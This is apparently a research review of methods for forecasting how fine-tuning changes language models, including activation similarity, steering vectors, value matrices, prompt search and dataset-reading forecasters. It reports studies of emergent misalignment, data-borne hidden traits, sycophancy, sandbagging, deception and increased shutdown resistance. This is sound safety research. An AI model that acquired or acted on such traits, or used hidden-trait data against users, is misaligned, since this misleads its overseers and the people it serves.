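| Training data compared | Base model | Mean cosine similarity |
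|---|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

The similarity was high between datasets in a conversational format and much lower when one dataset was in code. Nadaf also found that fine-tuning moved three models in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90, but all three had been trained on advice. That result is compatible with Li and colleagues' objection.

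They also tested whether the directions were interchangeable. An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar lack of transfer in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the medical model's own direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, but removing a code model's direction did not suppress it.

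A high cosine similarity can exaggerate how much two directions share, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated differences look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the activations, which reduced the similarity between the directions for financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Similarities between the four datasets they compared ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, with the highest between code and medical advice. They conclude that the datasets draw on a partly shared set of persona directions.

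Their explanation also involves the training method. If a task is far from what the model already represents and training can change the model only slightly, strengthening an existing persona may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. When training can change more, the model can learn a separate solution for the task. This would explain why low-rank training on insecure code caused more misalignment than full fine-tuning in their 32-billion-parameter model. Misalignment did not depend on rank in the same way in smaller Qwen models, so the explanation may not apply generally.

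### What the rival accounts predict

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning on insecure code with prompting a model to adopt an evil persona, either through an instruction to be evil or through eight examples of evil answers. Across four models, the mean correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 with the instruction, and 0.43 with the examples. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, so fine-tuning did not simply give them an evil character that applied equally to all prompts.

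However, the models differed widely around the average for the evil instruction. The value was −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and 0.69 in Gemma. The comparison is evidence against a complete change of character, but a persona could still become stronger on some prompts than on others.

The two accounts can be combined. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the activations on training and test prompts in broadly similar directions. At a middle layer, test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning shifted in directions more similar to theirs. A shared persona could describe the change in behaviour, while similarity to the training data would determine where the change is strongest.

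*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments on conditional misalignment by Dubiński and colleagues. Later harmless training, or mixing in harmless data, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts resembling the training context. Measuring the distance between training data and test prompts before training could help a developer include such prompts in the test suite.

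The accounts' predictions differ most clearly for datasets with similar harmful content but different formats. If one shared direction explains emergent misalignment, removing it should reduce misalignment in models trained on any of these datasets. If the direction depends on the data, a correction found with one dataset may fail to reduce the misalignment caused by another, or may increase it. The ablation results support the second prediction, but they cover only a few pairs of models.

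In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for each account comes from different models, data and training setups. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets with one procedure and measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall misalignment rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. A distance that predicts average harmfulness may therefore fail to predict an increase in one behaviour.

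## Simulating the effect of fine-tuning without training

Activation distance ranks test prompts by how close they lie to the training data, but does not indicate what a fine-tuned model will do on them. Some methods try to predict that behaviour by estimating the direction in which a dataset would push the model. A developer can then push the base model in that direction without training it and observe how its behaviour changes, or compare the directions of two kinds of training to judge whether one will affect the other.

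### Why adding a vector can stand in for training

Some support for this approach comes from *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers tell a teacher model in its system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of numbers, and the researchers remove any output that mentions the trait. They fine-tune a student with the same starting weights as the teacher on the remaining lists. Afterwards the student often names the owl as its favourite animal, although neither people nor language models can reliably detect the preference by reading the numbers. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student share a base model.

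In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect to a *steering vector*, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They computed this vector as the average difference between the teacher's activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. Adding this shift to the original model made it express the trait more often, and undoing the shift in the student removed over half the trait-related behaviour.

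The teacher's vector also helped predict which traits a student would learn. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how strongly they could make the original Qwen model prefer an animal by steering it and how strongly the trained student preferred that animal. Steering had no effect for four animals, and the students did not learn those preferences either. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked well but the student learned the preference only when trained for ten passes over the data instead of two.

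Subliminal learning occurred only under low-rank training in these experiments, so a vector may be a poor substitute for full fine-tuning. Even when the vector has the right direction, it can have the wrong length. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the shifts of 30 students had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with their teachers' directions but covered only 26% of the distance. A developer who has only a dataset also does not know the teacher's system prompt, so they must estimate the vector from the data.

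### Adding the average activation of the data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a simple estimate.

1. Run the base model on the n training examples and record the activation hᵢ at the last token of each, at every layer. At each layer, compute the average, h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ.
2. Run the base model on test prompts, replacing each activation a with ã = a + αh̄. The coefficient α sets the strength of the push.
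3. Score the responses. The forecast is P = (1/m) Σ Φ(rⱼ), where m is the number of responses and Φ(rⱼ) is 1 if response rⱼ shows the behaviour and 0 if not.

They tested this on data that carried a hidden preference for pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. The panda data consisted of number sequences, and the rest consisted of ordinary requests and answers. People and language models had screened out examples that seemed related to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

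| Target | Base model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan got the direction right but missed most of a very large change, and the one for New York was completely wrong. The average error was 40.5 percentage points, only slightly better than the 46.0 points from assuming that fine-tuning would change nothing.

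The method does better at ranking. The four forecast changes are in the same order as the real ones, from Reagan at the top to New York at the bottom. But a random ordering would match one time in 24, and the forecast changes for Reagan and pandas differ by only 0.2 points.

New York is a special case because fine-tuning on neutral data also cut the preference for it, to 0.8%. The collapse therefore probably came from something the biased and neutral runs had in common. Compared with the neutral run, the biased data may even have raised the preference slightly. A developer would still want to know about the collapse, which the forecast did not predict.

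### The choice of coefficient

Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and kept the result that brought out the trait most strongly while the model still wrote coherent text. Because setting α to 0 leaves the base model unchanged, a forecast chosen this way will almost never be lower than the base rate, so the procedure was very unlikely to predict the fall for New York.

It could not have predicted the size of the change for Reagan either. With an average over 32 training examples, the model named Reagan 4.4% of the time at α = −1, 9.4% at 0, 18.8% at 1 and 21.4% at 2. At 3, its text degenerated into repetition and the rate dropped to 3.2%. No setting came near 98.4%, so a better rule for choosing α would not have made the prediction accurate.

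One possible reason is that h̄ is an average rather than a difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that biased data have an average activation of (10, 0.5) and neutral data (10, 0.1). The bias is the 0.4 difference in the second coordinate. Adding the average for biased data mostly pushes the model along the first coordinate, which all text shares, and this could make the output incoherent before the bias becomes strong. Blank and colleagues avoid this by subtracting activations under a neutral prompt. A developer could similarly subtract the average activation on a neutral dataset.

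A comparison with neutral data would also show whether the method raises false alarms. Wang, Xu and colleagues report a forecast of 0% for all four targets on neutral data, but they enter 0 whenever the forecast differs from the base rate by less than a threshold, which varies with the model and task. The zeros therefore show that the differences were below the threshold, but not how large they were.

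To study the same question for safety, the researchers fully fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on apparently harmless data and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts. The base model's rate was 40.8%.

| Training data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some about safety topics | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Instructions, none about safety topics | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
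| Insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

All four forecasts were in the right direction, but some of the increase in the unsafe rate may have nothing to do with the data's content. For the instructions about safety, subtracting twice the average activation raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did, so shifting the activations may itself weaken the model's refusals. For the instructions without safety topics, subtracting the average left the rate at 40.4%, so the direction mattered there.

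The method's clearest advantage is its speed. On one graphics processor, a forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning on the panda data and 1,708 on the New York data. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, forecasts took 10% to 12% of the training time. These training runs are short enough that many developers could train the model and test it, so the time saved would matter more with larger datasets or many candidates. Four examples were enough to produce a rising forecast for Reagan, but every example in that dataset came from the biased teacher. Estimating the average from a few examples would be harder if only some of them were biased.

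### Predicting how training on one value affects others

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied side effects on a larger scale. They took 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or avoiding a preachy tone, from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained separate models on 49 of these values and tested each model on all 66.

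The experiments used two training methods on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning used 5,000 responses that follow the value being trained. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one, used 4,000 pairs per value. The tests were 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions.

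Let a be the base model's average score for following value v₂, from 0 to 1, and a′ its score after training on value v₁. The effect of the training is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, or (a′ − a)/a if a′ < a

If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5. The *generalisation matrix* contains the values of G, with one row for each of the 49 trained values and one column for each of the 66 tested values. In Qwen3-8B after DPO, G averaged 0.33 for the targeted value. The average size of the effect on other values was 0.18, more than half as large.

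To predict the matrix, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a vector and assumed that training on one value would help another if their vectors had a high cosine similarity. They compared five kinds of vector.

- *Description embeddings* come from a separate model that turns the value's written definition into a vector.
- *Behaviour embeddings* use the same separate model on responses that follow or oppose the value, and take the average difference.
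- *Weight differences* come from two small fine-tuning runs, one towards the supporting responses and one towards the opposing ones.
- *Persona vectors* are the average difference between the base model's activations on the two kinds of response.
- *Gradients* show how the activations would have to change to reduce the DPO loss, averaged over pairs of responses.

The base models wrote these responses, following instructions to support or oppose each value. None of the vectors used the real fine-tuning data, so they predict the effect of training on a value rather than on a particular dataset. Using the real DPO pairs slightly improved the predictions from persona vectors, though the improvement was not statistically significant, and made those from gradients worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that responses written to support or oppose a value differ more sharply than the real pairs.

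Persona vectors and gradients predicted best. The highest correlation over all the experiments was 0.45, which corresponds to about 20% of the variance in ranks. Description embeddings were almost useless, at 0.05, and behaviour embeddings fell in between. Two values can therefore have similar descriptions without training on one affecting the other. For persona vectors, the researchers chose the layer that steered the model best in tests, without looking at the matrix. The similarities barely depended on this choice, so the 0.45 is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of layer.

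### Effects that run one way

The cosine similarity of v₁ to v₂ always equals that of v₂ to v₁, but training effects need not be symmetric, which limits how well cosine similarity can predict them. If G(v₁, v₂) is 0.6 and G(v₂, v₁) is 0, a symmetric predictor must give the same number for both, such as their average of 0.3. To measure this limit, Liu and colleagues made each matrix symmetric and correlated it with the original. The average correlation was 0.89, which they treat as the ceiling for any symmetric predictor. The best vectors reached only half that correlation, so most of their error must have another cause.

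One-way effects may matter more for other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards dozens of behaviours and scored every response on 67 of them. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure must get the sign of one of these effects wrong. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variance in side effects.

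Ong and colleagues used a two-part forecast instead of similarity. They learned from ordinary text how a change at one layer affects a later layer, then used a probe at the later layer to detect the target behaviour. The method correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged as major. The size of an effect depended mainly on the target behaviour and much less on what they steered towards. These results are for steering, so the method would need a separate test on fine-tuned models.

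A developer may predict the effects of fine-tuning better by using results from another model. The generalisation matrices of different base models correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same, and at 0.58 to 0.68 when one model was trained with supervised fine-tuning and the other with DPO. Even the lower range is well above 0.45. The models shared training data and test scenarios, which probably accounts for some of the agreement, and this approach only works for values that someone has already measured. But it provides a high baseline for predictors based on activations. The gap between the two ranges also shows that the training method affects which values change together.

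Persona vectors also helped predict how firmly a model will hold several values at once, which the matrix does not cover. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a response that went against those values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned to their values more often when the six persona vectors were similar to one another, with a correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured with description embeddings, the correlation was 0.12 and not significant.

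### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

Wang, Xu and colleagues' method requires choosing a behaviour to test, and Liu and colleagues' method requires a list of values, but a developer may not know what to look for. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) instead searches a preference dataset for anything that distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

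They extract features from both responses with a sparse autoencoder, group related features, and sort the response pairs into clusters by topic. For each pair i, a score uᵢ is positive if a group of features appears more in the preferred response and negative if it appears more in the rejected one. The signal in a cluster is

Δ = (average u inside the cluster) − (average u outside it)

Suppose u for features related to refusing a request averages −0.30 among pairs about dangerous requests and 0.05 elsewhere. Then Δ is −0.35, and the developer can expect training to make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. Subtracting the average outside the group removes differences that are present across the whole dataset. For instance, preferred responses may be longer, which makes many features more likely to appear in them. A language model then describes each group in words.

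Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci, a public preference dataset, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO. The predicted changes in features explained 90% of the variance in the observed changes. A second version, which predicts effects on particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Some of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

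These figures are much higher than those for persona vectors, but the task is easier. The prompts used to measure the changes came from Dolci, so the comparison is in-distribution. The method also predicts changes in the same features it extracts from the data, rather than how often a behaviour occurs.

There is some evidence that the predictions hold outside the dataset. The analysis found that Dolci often rewards compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did refuse fewer harmful requests on separate safety benchmarks. The analysis also found that Dolci rewards flattery in answers to a cluster of physics prompts. The trained model flattered users more on new prompts written to match that cluster, but its sycophancy on general benchmarks, which was already high before DPO, barely changed.

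A correctly identified feature may not change independently of others. The researchers trained probes to detect specific formatting, such as bold text, and used them to remove matching tokens from the training data. This reduced other kinds of formatting too, so the probes seem to have detected a general style. Filtering out examples of questionable fan fiction did not stop DPO from increasing it. The supervised data from an earlier stage of training contained many more such examples, and a method that examines only the preference data would miss their influence.

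### Searching for a prompt that explains the data

Another way to describe a dataset's effect is to find instructions that would make the base model produce the same data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for the system prompt s that minimises

L(s) = average of −ln p(y | x, s)

where p(y | x, s) is the probability that the base model gives to the training response y after seeing the query x. This is the usual fine-tuning loss, except that the weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes.

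If a teacher with system prompt s\* wrote the responses, the expected loss equals

H + KL(p(· | x, s\*) ‖ p(· | x, s)), averaged over queries

where H is the randomness in the teacher's answers, which does not depend on s. The KL divergence is zero when s is s\* and, under mild conditions, positive for every other prompt. With unlimited and unfiltered data, the prompt that fits best is therefore the one that the teacher had, even if the responses are only numbers.

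Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so the method, called SALVE, approximates the search.

1. Put 128 trainable vectors in place of the system prompt's tokens and adjust them by gradient descent until the base model predicts the data well.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. Build the text one sentence at a time. In each round, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, measure the loss of all 64 on a sample of the data, and keep the best four.

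Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested their search method on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 searches, the recovered prompt named the right animal. For example, one prompt recovered from the cat data began by describing an assistant "with a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also turns trained vectors into words succeeded in 7 of 20 searches, and seven other search methods never succeeded. Compared with Qwen's default prompt, the recovered prompts reduced loss by about three quarters as much as the true prompts did. The base model named the animal 88% of the time when given the recovered prompts and 98% of the time when given the true ones.

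The search finds what the data contain, which is not always what a student model learns. It also identified the animal in data from Llama models, although fine-tuning those models on the data barely changed their preferences. Its prediction was therefore wrong for that training run. But the same models did acquire the preferences when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the layer that turns tokens into vectors, so whether the prediction is correct depends on how the model is trained.

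The searches came closer to predicting the effect of training when the researchers diluted the Qwen data with unrelated numbers. They began to produce prompts that named the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to prefer it. The searches were much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but the search selected another, sometimes because a more general prompt fitted the data better.

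The method also worked on preference data that other people had written. Hu, Koyejo and Potts selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs because they matched a hidden prompt to be sycophantic or evil. For most of the five models they tested, at least one of three searches produced a prompt from which another language model could identify the trait. Searches on randomly chosen pairs almost never did. Some recovered prompts contained irrelevant made-up details, such as the phrase "very judgmental about carbs" in a prompt about giving only compliments.

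All the main tests used data constructed to carry a hidden trait. An ordinary dataset may have several effects that no single prompt describes. If fine-tuning teaches a model a new skill, there may be no prompt that reproduces the change.

### What each method requires

The methods differ in how much access they need and in how much the developer must already suspect.

| Method | Access to the base model | Behaviour named in advance? | Examples |
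|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | Read and change activations | Yes | Training data |
| Behaviour embeddings | Text output | Yes | Responses for and against each value |
| Persona vectors | Read activations; steer to choose a layer | Yes | Responses for and against each value |
| Gradients | Activations and gradients | Yes | Responses for and against each value |
| Weight differences | Fine-tune the weights | Yes | Responses for and against each value |
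| Feature comparison | Activations and a sparse autoencoder | No | Preferred and rejected responses |
| Prompt search | Gradients and token probabilities | No | Training data |

A developer with full access could start with a method that doesn't require specifying a behaviour in advance, then use its output to decide what to test. A recovered prompt is especially convenient because the developer can prompt the base model with it and run any test. Hu, Koyejo and Potts checked this approach only for the animal preferences, so it is unclear whether a prompted model would also show the fine-tuned model's other side effects.

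Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through its provider's interface usually cannot see activations or gradients. In that case, they can use only one of these methods, behaviour embeddings, which needs just the model's text and a list of values to compare.

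## Forecasts made by reading the dataset

A developer who cannot see a model's activations can still read the training data. Chen and colleagues used language models to read fine-tuning datasets and forecast which kinds of bad behaviour would follow. Their method also works for closed models, because it needs only the dataset and the model's answers to test questions. But some harmful datasets look ordinary to a reader. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of such datasets and tested whether people and language models could predict their effects.

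### The forecasting questions

Each question in Chen and colleagues' benchmark combines a model, a dataset and a failure mode. For example, would fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a certain set of business advice make it flatter users more often? The forecaster answers with a probability. The benchmark covers 17 models, 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each, and 16 failure modes, including deception, flattery, resisting shutdown and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing poor work).

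| Type of dataset | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw | 10 | One failure mode in one field, such as financial forecasts that hide uncertainty |
| Harmless | 6 | Checked questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law |
| Mixed | 16 | Real instruction data from Dolci or UltraChat, with 0% to 50% flawed examples added |

The researchers measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions. In one question, a user says that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a smart move. Three of the four replies are reasonable, and the fourth praises the plan. The model answers every question 20 times, and its score is the share of answers that pick the bad reply.

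An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than harmless fine-tuning usually produces. The threshold for the second condition is

τ = μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes in the same model's score after fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets. They chose K for each model so that harmless fine-tuning would rarely pass. Suppose that μ is 0.2 percentage points, σ is 0.4 and K is 3. The threshold is then 1.4 points, so a rise from 3% to 4% doesn't count, while a rise from 3% to 5% counts if it is also significant.

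Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster on 12 weaker models and 20 datasets, then tested it on the five most capable models and nine other datasets. Not every model was fine-tuned on every dataset, so the test set comes from 27 fine-tuning runs. These runs give 426 questions, 95 of which (22%) have a positive answer.

The nine test datasets include only two kinds of planted flaw. Four contain flattery, one contains sandbagging, and the other four have no planted flaw. A forecaster can therefore rank the datasets well by recognising those two flaws, which is easier than finding an unknown problem in data that nobody designed to be harmful.

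### Four signals and a regression

The best forecaster combines four signals.

- The *base rate*, α, is how often the failure mode emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs.
- The *specific push*, γ, is how coherently the dataset encourages this failure mode. An agent based on GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report with some of the examples and gives a score from 0 to 100. The researchers average five such scores.
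- The *broad push*, B, is the dataset's highest γ for any of the 16 failure modes.
- The *starting rate*, b, is how often the model picks the bad reply before fine-tuning.

A *logistic regression* adds up the signals with fitted weights and converts the total into a probability:

z = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training data. Some invented cases, all with an average starting rate, show how the formula behaves.

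| Dataset and failure mode | α | B | γ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12% |
| Suspicious dataset, rare failure mode | −1 | 1 | 1 | 26% |
| Suspicious dataset, average failure mode | 0 | 1 | 1 | 48% |
| Suspicious dataset, common failure mode | 1 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| Clean dataset, common failure mode | 1 | −1 | −1 | 5% |

B is the largest of the γ scores and correlates with γ at 0.97, so the regression cannot reliably separate their effects. The negative weight on γ therefore does not mean that encouraging a behaviour makes it less likely. Removing γ leaves the accuracy unchanged.

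Chen and colleagues chose a simple regression because the forecaster has to extrapolate to stronger models. More flexible methods did better on new datasets with the weaker models, but worse on the stronger ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Prompting a frontier model to make the forecast directly worked poorly. Chen and colleagues gave 17 such models 100 examples from the dataset, a description of the target model and its starting rate, and the rule for a positive answer. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where chance is 0.5. Showing two of the better models more examples did not help.

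Models did no better at forecasting their own behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.448. The models forecasting themselves were weaker than the frontier models and may be worse forecasters in general, so this result is not clear evidence that models lack insight into how training will change them.

The combined forecaster reached 0.801. The table compares it with always predicting the share of positives and with other methods, including Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines.

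| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.22 | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Inkling, prompted | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Combined forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The combined forecaster's Brier score is 46% below the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5, but only 23% below the score from always forecasting 0.22. Compared with always forecasting 0.22, it reduces the typical gap between forecast and outcome (the square root of the Brier score) from 0.42 to 0.37. A developer could do almost as well as that constant without seeing the test results, by always forecasting the 25% rate of positives in the training data.

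When GPT-5.6 Sol was prompted with the same signals as the regression, it ranked the questions nearly as well, but its probabilities were worse than the constant forecast. The regression was fitted to past outcomes, which show how often a given set of signals leads to a positive answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had the rule for a positive answer but not the numerical threshold.

The combined forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of question, and a developer asks 100 questions of which 22 have a positive answer, it would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 and raise about 24 false alarms. Roughly four in ten warnings would then be correct. Such warnings could help a developer decide what to test, but they would be a poor reason to reject a dataset outright.

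The reported standard error of the AUROC, about 0.03, is probably too small because it assumes the 426 questions are independent, although they come from 27 runs on nine datasets. When Chen and colleagues split the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### What the forecaster can tell apart

An overall AUROC reflects both how well a forecaster identifies dangerous datasets and how well it identifies common failure modes. Chen and colleagues separated these abilities by also computing AUROC within each failure mode and within each dataset. For these scores, they fitted the forecaster on slightly less data than they used for the main version.

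| Signals | All questions | Within a failure mode | Within a dataset | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 | 0.153 |
| Base rate and starting rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 | 0.148 |
| Base rate, starting rate and broad push | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.133 |

The base rate alone beats every directly prompted frontier model, but it gives all datasets the same forecast for a given failure mode, so it cannot help a developer choose between them. Reading the data raises AUROC within a failure mode from 0.700 to 0.800, which is the most useful result for making that choice.

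Reading a dataset can help the forecaster identify whether it is likely to cause problems, but adds almost nothing to predictions of which failure modes will emerge. Once the forecaster has judged a dataset harmful, it predicts those mainly from how often each has occurred in the past, so its forecasts reveal little about how that dataset's effects will differ from those of other harmful datasets.

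Most of the improvement in the Brier score also comes from information available without reading the dataset. Replacing the constant forecast with one that uses the base rate and starting rate lowers the score by 0.025, and adding the broad push lowers it by another 0.015.

The forecaster also distinguishes poorly between models, because the starting rate is its only signal that depends on the model. Models with a lower starting rate were slightly more likely to get a positive label, partly because the label measures an increase. In the training data, about 40% of the variation in outcomes remained after accounting for the failure mode, the dataset and the model separately. Some of this is label noise, and the rest reflects how particular models respond to particular datasets, which the signals barely capture.

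### Using forecasts to filter data

If a forecaster can recognise harmful patterns, removing the examples that contain them might prevent the side effect. Chen and colleagues gave a language model the forecasts and their reasons, then had it remove suspicious examples from a dataset.

They first tried this on a mixture in which a quarter of the examples contained flattery and a quarter contained sandbagging. Without the forecasts, the model found 2% of the sandbagging examples. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and the forecasts raised it to 21%.

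The researchers then filtered out 244 of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations and compared this with removing 244 at random. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of bad replies, averaged over 15 failure modes and ignoring decreases.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
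| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecast-based filtering gave lower rates than no filtering in all three models, but random removal gave an even lower rate in GPT-4.1. The changes in Nemotron and GPT-4.1 were also smaller than half a percentage point, a difference Chen and colleagues describe as too small to matter in practice. Filtering had more room to help when they added flattery to a tenth of the data, and it reduced the increase by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron.

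These results all come from multiple-choice questions. To test open-ended behaviour, the researchers used Petri, a tool in which one model holds a long conversation with the model under test and another scores how concerning the tested model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. The original GPT-4.1 scored 2.82 on average. It scored 2.95 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered conversations and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In shorter conversations of up to ten turns, the model fine-tuned on filtered conversations did no better than the one fine-tuned on unfiltered conversations.

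The audit tested filtering on data with little misalignment to remove, so it does not show that the forecasts are wrong about open-ended behaviour. However, the forecaster learned from multiple-choice labels, and choosing a bad reply from a list is different from producing one in conversation. A forecaster trained on the results of open-ended audits would give a more direct test.

### Datasets with surprising side effects

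Ye and colleagues measured side effects by having a language model score open-ended answers. Their 6,575 small datasets came from an automatic search, and each one made a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model show one of eight target behaviours more often, such as resisting shutdown, answering as if it lived in the nineteenth century, or recommending academic careers.

Language models rated many of these datasets as natural as real instruction data. One of the datasets contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

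Three versions of GPT-5.6 read each dataset and chose which of the eight behaviours the dataset was meant to increase. All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been wrong for about 67%, so most of the datasets contain clues that a language model can use. In a separate test without a list of options, Claude Opus 4.8 named up to four possible side effects for each dataset. For 19% of the datasets, none of these matched the target behaviour.

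These rates do not measure how often side effects would surprise a developer in practice. Part of the search favoured datasets whose effects language models failed to predict, so the collection is harder to predict than ordinary data. But the multiple-choice test is easier than a real forecast in one respect, because the forecaster is told that the dataset increases one of eight listed behaviours.

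### Researchers against a frontier model

Ye and colleagues also tested 25 machine learning researchers on 64 of the datasets, chosen to vary in how natural and how predictable they seemed. They excluded four who failed a check question with an obvious answer. The other 21 made 168 predictions, each time choosing from the eight behaviours.

Ye and colleagues originally counted a prediction as correct only if it named the target behaviour. After the study ended, they found that many datasets increased several behaviours, so they also scored a prediction as correct if it named any of these.

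| What counts as correct | Chance | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset increased | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| The target behaviour only | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Chance accuracy is 50% under the broader scoring because each dataset increased about four of the eight behaviours on average. The broader scoring is fairer to someone who correctly predicts an unintended effect, but it also rewards naming a common behaviour without understanding the dataset.

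Resisting shutdown was one such behaviour. In the study, 67% of the datasets increased it, so a forecaster who always named it would have been right slightly more often than the researchers were. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the target behaviour, it usually named shutdown resistance, which explains most of the difference between its two scores. The stricter score is better evidence that the model can link a particular dataset to a particular effect.

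Ye and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on their data made the model more likely to engage with questions about being shut down, which the original model often answered with standard disclaimers. If so, some of these increases may have little to do with the content of each dataset. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring a larger change than harmless fine-tuning produces, while Ye and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model only with the original.

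The researchers did slightly better than chance under both kinds of scoring. They scored 24 percentage points above chance on datasets that all three automated forecasters had predicted correctly, and 5 points above chance on those that all three got wrong. They were more accurate when they felt more confident. More time might have improved their results, as they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and saw only ten of its roughly 150 examples unless they asked for more, which they did in 35% of trials.

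GPT-5.6 Sol did much better here than when Chen and colleagues prompted it directly. In their test, it answered 48.8% of a balanced set of questions correctly. The results aren't directly comparable because Ye and colleagues told the forecaster that a side effect existed and asked which one, while Chen and colleagues asked whether a named effect would exceed a threshold. A developer needs to know both, and a model that can identify the likely direction of a change may still be unable to judge its size.

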